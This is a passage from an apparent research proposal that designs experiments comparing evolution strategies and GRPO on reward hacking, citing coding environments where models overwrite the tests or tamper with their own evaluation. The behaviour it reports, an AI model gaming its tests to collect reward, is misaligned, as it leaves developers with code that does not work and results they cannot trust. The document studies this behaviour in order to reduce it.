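|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare ES and GRPO at equal proxy reward | ES hacks less | Both hack equally | Both hack equally | ES hacks less, unless KL is equal too | ES hacks less |
| Train both until the reward stops rising | ES stays clean | ES stays clean at a lower reward | ES hacks late | ES hacks once it has drifted far enough | ES hacks late or never |
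| Raise σ, keep the distance moved constant | ES hacks less | No change | No change | No change | ES hacks more |
| Add noise to hacked and honest models | Hacked models lose reward faster | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Start ES from a hacked model | ES abandons the exploit | ES keeps it | ES keeps it | ES keeps it | ES keeps it |
| Let ES copies sample their answers | ES stays clean | ES stays clean | ES stays clean | ES stays clean | ES hacks |
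| Run GRPO at low temperature | GRPO still hacks | GRPO still hacks | GRPO still hacks | GRPO still hacks | GRPO hacks less |
| Make the exploit pay more than honest work | ES hacks above some ratio of pay | ES hacks only if its reward catches up with GRPO's | ES hacks late | ES hacks once it has drifted far enough | Pay matters only after a copy produces the exploit |
| Raise the exploit's starting probability | Little change | ES hacks more easily | ES hacks sooner | ES hacks, like its base model | ES hacks once the exploit is the likeliest answer |

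The explanations can also be true together. If smoothing and exploration both protect ES, some rows will show a mixture of the two predictions.

### Environments that could host the runs

*Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* ends with the suggestion that someone try ES in an existing reward-hacking environment. At least two coding environments are now suitable, because in both, GRPO reliably produces reward hacking and a program can check whether an answer was honest.

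In *Steering RL Training*, Ariahw, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A flaw in the setup lets the model's code replace the function that tests that code. The prompt names the function but does not mention the flaw. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every GRPO run without countermeasures, it found the loophole in about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models then hacked in about 79% of test answers. In another 14%, the program was correct but the model had still tried to replace the test. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

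The second environment, from Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), also uses LeetCode problems. It gives the model permission to alter its own evaluation but doesn't tell it to. Wu and Tang built it as a stress test and don't claim that real training systems are set up this way. They tested four models. From the first step, the models tried to tamper with the evaluation in many of their answers, but most attempts failed. They went back to honest attempts for a while, and when those rarely succeeded, they returned to tampering in a form that worked. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

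| Environment | Model | Hacking without training on the loophole | Hacking after GRPO with the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariahw and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.09%, including failed attempts | about 79% |
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini | 2.5% | 99.9% |
| Wu and Tang | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.9% | 78.9% |
| Wu and Tang | Qwen3-4B | not reported | 79.0% |
| Wu and Tang | Qwen3-8B | not reported | 75.2% |

The baselines are not quite comparable, because the 0.09% comes from the untrained model, while Wu and Tang's 2.5% and 1.9% come from models that were trained with GRPO without access to the evaluation and then given access in the test.

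These rates depend heavily on the prompt and the model. When Ariahw and colleagues added a sentence explaining how the tests work, the trained model hacked about 21% of the time, though they ran that version only once. EleutherAI's Qwen models learned to hack very slowly, but it found that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized hacking across coding problems much more readily after supervised fine-tuning. The experiment should therefore start with a few GRPO runs, before any ES runs, to check that the chosen model and prompt produce hacking at all.

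Both environments involve code and a sudden jump in reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* pairs a similar coding environment with a medical conversation environment that partly rewards sycophancy, a less abrupt exploit. The base model probably already flatters patients to some degree, so greedily decoded copies would easily find this exploit. If an ES run did not become more sycophantic there, that would count against the explanation that ES avoids reward hacks because it fails to find them.

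### How to count a hack

Ariahw and colleagues count an answer as a hack if the program fails the full set of real tests but passes the model's own replacement for them. A run counts as hacked if hacked answers outnumber correct ones at some training step.

The definition for a run needs to change for ES, because the answers in an ES training step come from noisy copies of the model that the developer doesn't keep. A fair count would sample the central model's answers on fresh problems at regular intervals, and would do the same for GRPO. One answer per problem is too few. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that ES-trained models keep more varied answers than GRPO-trained ones, so an ES model could sometimes hack even if its most likely answer is never a hack. Ariahw and colleagues sampled ten answers per problem.

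The count should also include true performance. Wu and Tang measure hacking when the model has access to the evaluation, and coding ability when it doesn't. Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of LeetCode test problems after training with access and 15.2% after training without it. A method that teaches the model nothing could score well on the hacking measure, and only the coding measure would show that.

Where no program can tell a hack from an honest answer, researchers often use a language model as the judge. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested such judges in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest, and the hacks fall into 54 categories. A coding agent wrote the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored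 63% when it saw several sessions side by side and 45% when it saw them one at a time. The score is a macro F1, which penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. Newer models may do better.

Researchers can't train models in TRACE, but they can use it to test a judge before relying on it. Passing that test would not be enough, because Ariahw and colleagues' judge was 67% accurate at identifying hacks on held-out examples but about 50% accurate during training. If ES and GRPO produce hacks that look different, a judge could miss more of one method's hacks than the other's and make their hacking rates appear to differ when they don't. The coding environments are safer for the main comparison because they identify hacks with real tests instead of a judge.

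### Comparing ES and GRPO at the same reward

ES resists reward hacking only if it hacks less than GRPO at the same proxy reward. To test this, researchers could choose several reward levels in advance, save checkpoints of each run every few steps, and compare how much the ES and GRPO models hack when they first reach each level.

Comparing the methods after a set number of steps can mislead, because the result depends on the number chosen. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, ES answered 68.1% of chemistry questions correctly after 100 steps and 76.5% after 300, while GRPO reached 74.9%. ES would therefore have looked like the weaker optimizer at 100 steps and the stronger one at 300.

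In the coding environments, comparing models at matched reward is informative only below about 1 point, where a model could have earned its reward either honestly or by hacking. Wu and Tang give 0.5 points for a program that compiles and 3 more if it passes all the tests. If every program compiles, a model that honestly solves 15.2% of problems averages about 0.96 points, and a model that always hacks averages 3.5. Two models that both average 3 points must therefore both be hacking, so their equal hacking rates would follow from the scoring and would not show whether ES resists hacking.

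The conciseness task doesn't have this ceiling, since honest short answers earn the maximum reward. A better version would use a few hundred questions instead of two and record how many answers are correct. Researchers could then match runs at any reward level.

Even when ES and GRPO are compared at the same reward, smoothing, exploration or staying close to the base model could still explain why ES hacks less. Researchers could test the last explanation by raising GRPO's KL penalty until GRPO diverges from the base model as much as ES does at the same reward. If GRPO still hacks more, closeness to the base model does not explain the difference.

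Training both methods until the reward stops rising is the only experiment in the table that separates weaker pressure from slower progress. The reward would have to stay level for a long time to be convincing as a plateau, and a population larger than 30 would help keep random drift from breaking the model before then.

### Changing the noise without changing the distance

If the smoothing explanation is right, raising the noise scale σ should reduce hacking, because more noise averages out fragile exploits more thoroughly. The exploration explanation predicts the opposite, because more noise makes greedily decoded copies of the model more likely to write something unusual.

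Existing experiments can't separate the effects of noise and distance travelled, because Qiu and colleagues and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* both tied the learning rate α to the noise scale σ. Runs with more noise therefore also moved the weights farther.

The two are easy to separate because the random-walk estimate of the distance from the base model depends on α, the number of steps and the population size, but not on σ. Researchers could hold α at 0.0005 and run ES with σ = 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002, and all three sets of runs would end up about equally far from the base model.

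Changing σ could have a large effect in either direction. In the earlier example of an exploit that is fragile in 1,000 directions, with a peak 0.01 wide, smoothing leaves about 29% of the exploit's reward at σ = 0.0005, 0.7% at σ = 0.001, and almost nothing at σ = 0.002. But a larger σ also increases exploration, which has the opposite effect. If σ = 0.001 typically changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of 2.7, σ = 0.002 should change it by a factor of about 7.4. By the earlier estimate, a symbol with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would then appear about 0.8 times in 60,000 greedy answers, instead of practically never.

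The comparison needs two checks. The first is that honest performance rises in all three sets of runs, which would show that ES still learns at every noise scale. A small σ produces more tied scores, and a large one may ruin the copies. The second is that KL divergence from the base model is similar across the noise scales, because equal distance in weights does not guarantee equal change in behaviour. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that a small subset of larger weight changes accounts for most of the effect of ES and that most of the others contribute little. If KL divergence differs between the noise scales, staying near the base model could still explain a difference in hacking.

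### Noise around hacked models

The most direct test of smoothing is to add noise to the weights of hacked and honest models and compare how fast their reward falls. This needs little training, and GRPO runs in one of the coding environments, with and without the loophole, would supply both kinds of model.

Testing 100 noisy copies at each of five noise sizes on 200 problems takes 100,000 answers per model, about twice the 51,200 that one GRPO run generates in Ariahw and colleagues' setup. The noise is large compared with the change GRPO makes to the weights. In a model with 4 billion parameters, noise of σ = 0.001 moves the weights a distance of about 63, whereas GRPO moved Qwen3-4B's weights by 1.0 on Countdown.

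The result may well count against the smoothing explanation in the coding environments. A model that tampers with the evaluation writes much the same few lines for every problem, like a model that gives the same symbol to every question, so noise may damage honest solutions before it damages the tampering.

A second way to examine the same landscape is to mix the weights of two trained models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* mixed an ES model with a GRPO model in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75% and found no significant drop in accuracy, although the ES model was about 87 to 107 times as far from the base model as the GRPO model was. Mixing a hacked GRPO model with a clean ES model in the same way would show whether a region of low reward lies between them. If none does, something other than a barrier kept ES away from the exploit.

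Starting ES from a model that already hacks its reward would test the smoothing explanation. If the exploit is fragile, the noisy copies have a higher average reward elsewhere in weight space, so ES should move away from it. The other four explanations don't predict this. The experiment would need a control run that replaces the copies' scores with random numbers, so that the weights drift just as far without any reward signal. If the exploit disappears equally fast in the control, drift explains the loss.

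The experiment would also end immediately if all 30 copies hacked successfully and earned full marks, because ES would have no score differences to base an update on. That result would clearly show that the exploit is not fragile at this noise scale.

### Decoding, pay and starting probability

Exploration is the easiest explanation to isolate, because the decoding temperature can change while everything else stays the same. One set of ES runs would sample each copy's answers at a temperature of 1, and one set of GRPO runs would sample at 0.3 and also compute token probabilities at 0.3. If ES starts to hack and GRPO hacks less, ES's resistance came from greedy decoding.

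In Ariahw and colleagues' environment, the model initially hacks or attempts to hack in 0.09% of its answers, so GRPO, which samples 256 answers per step, gets one of these about once every four steps. Whether greedy copies would also produce one depends on how these answers are spread across problems. If every problem carries a tiny chance of a hack, greedy decoding would hide it, but if about one problem in 1,100 triggers a hack nearly every time, greedy copies would produce it as soon as that problem came up. Sampling a few thousand answers per problem from the untrained model would show which case holds.

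Varying the reward for the exploit would test smoothing more finely. The program in these environments identifies which answers are hacks, so it can give them 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the reward of honest solutions. If smoothing protects ES, hacking should begin at some ratio, and that ratio measures how fragile the exploit is. In the earlier example with peaks 10σ wide, ES would switch to the exploit at a ratio of 2 if the exploit had about 140 more fragile directions than honest work, and at a ratio of 4 if it had about 280 more. If exploration protects ES, the ratio should make no difference as long as no copy produces the exploit.

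Wu and Tang varied how much honest solutions could contribute to training. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the earlier hacking took over. Both changes would also work for ES. Giving hacks and honest solutions the same reward per success would still favor hacking overall, since a hack succeeds nearly every time and an honest attempt rarely does.

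Raising the exploit's starting probability is the least useful experiment for separating the explanations, because four of the five predict more hacking, but the shape of the increase may help. Researchers could fine-tune the base model on a mixture of honest and hacked examples, as Khalifa and colleagues did, until it hacks in 1%, 10% or 60% of answers. Under GRPO, hacking should emerge faster and become more common as the starting rate increases. Under ES with copies that decode greedily, the exploration explanation predicts little change until the exploit becomes the most likely answer, and then a jump.

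### How many runs

Hacking tends to either become widespread in a run or not appear at all. In most of Ariahw and colleagues' runs with countermeasures, hacking either stopped completely or ended at a rate of 40% to 60%. Each run therefore counts as one observation, even if it produces thousands of answers.

The number of runs needed depends on the two hacking rates, p₁ and p₂, and their average p̄. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs

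n = ( 1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Share of GRPO runs that hack | Share of ES runs that hack | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 7 |
| 100% | 50% | 11 |
| 50% | 10% | 20 |
| 50% | 25% | 58 |
| 25% | 10% | 100 |

Distinguishing a 50% hacking rate from a 10% rate takes about 20 runs per method, or about 25 with Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small samples. With four runs per method, as in the conciseness experiment, the exact test gives a significant result only if every run of one method hacks and no run of the other does. If the true rates were 50% and 10%, that would happen about 4% of the time.

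In both coding environments, GRPO without countermeasures hacked in essentially every run. This high rate reduces the number of runs needed, but it means ES could not hack noticeably more often than GRPO. Recording the step at which hacking starts, as the *SimHack* study did, would give more information per run and could show whether ES starts hacking earlier or later than GRPO.

The cost would be moderate, about $800 for 20 GRPO runs and roughly $10,000 for 20 ES runs. Each GRPO run took Ariahw and colleagues about three hours on four H200 GPUs, which cost about $40 at the prices they paid. Manifund's funding page for the project, *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, lists $7,909 for the whole study. An ES run with the settings of *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (30 copies, 200 problems each, 100 steps) generates 600,000 answers, about 12 times as many as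 one of these GRPO runs. The ES estimate assumes that cost grows in proportion to the number of answers.

Testing each copy on fewer problems would take less compute but make the scores noisier. By the formula in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, two copies that each solve 15% of problems on average tie at least 20% of the time with 16 problems and about 6% of the time with 200. With 30 copies, 16 problems might be enough.

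Both methods should also train the same weights. Ariahw and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters, while Qiu and colleagues used ES to change every weight in the model, so a difference between the methods could come from the adapters.

### Where to start, and what would stay unclear

If only one experiment can be run, it should be the sweep over σ, with the learning rate fixed and each run continued until its reward stops rising. It is the only experiment with three distinct outcomes. Less hacking at higher σ would favour smoothing, more hacking would favour exploration, and the absence of a trend would point to the other three explanations. The sweep would need 60 ES runs, 20 at each of three noise scales.

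The effects of smoothing and exploration could cancel out in the sweep and leave no visible trend, so the decoding swap is the best follow-up. If ES produces no hacking at any noise scale, the sweep would show that ES resists this exploit but not why. Adding noise to hacked GRPO models would then be the better test, and it takes little enough compute to run first in any case.

Weaker pressure and slower progress would remain hard to separate because they differ only in what happens eventually. A reward that has been level for 5,000 steps may start to rise again after 6,000. In the Qbert runs, one of three found the bug between the first hour and the fifth, so an exploit can stay undiscovered for more than an hour.

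Smoothing and staying near the base model are also hard to tell apart, because noise may affect both. A larger σ could keep ES away from fragile exploits, but the same averaging could also keep it away from unusual answers in general, which would lower its KL divergence from the base model. Researchers can fix how far the weights move, but KL divergence is an outcome of training. If they selected runs that happened to have equal KL, they would be comparing unusual runs from one noise scale with typical runs from another.
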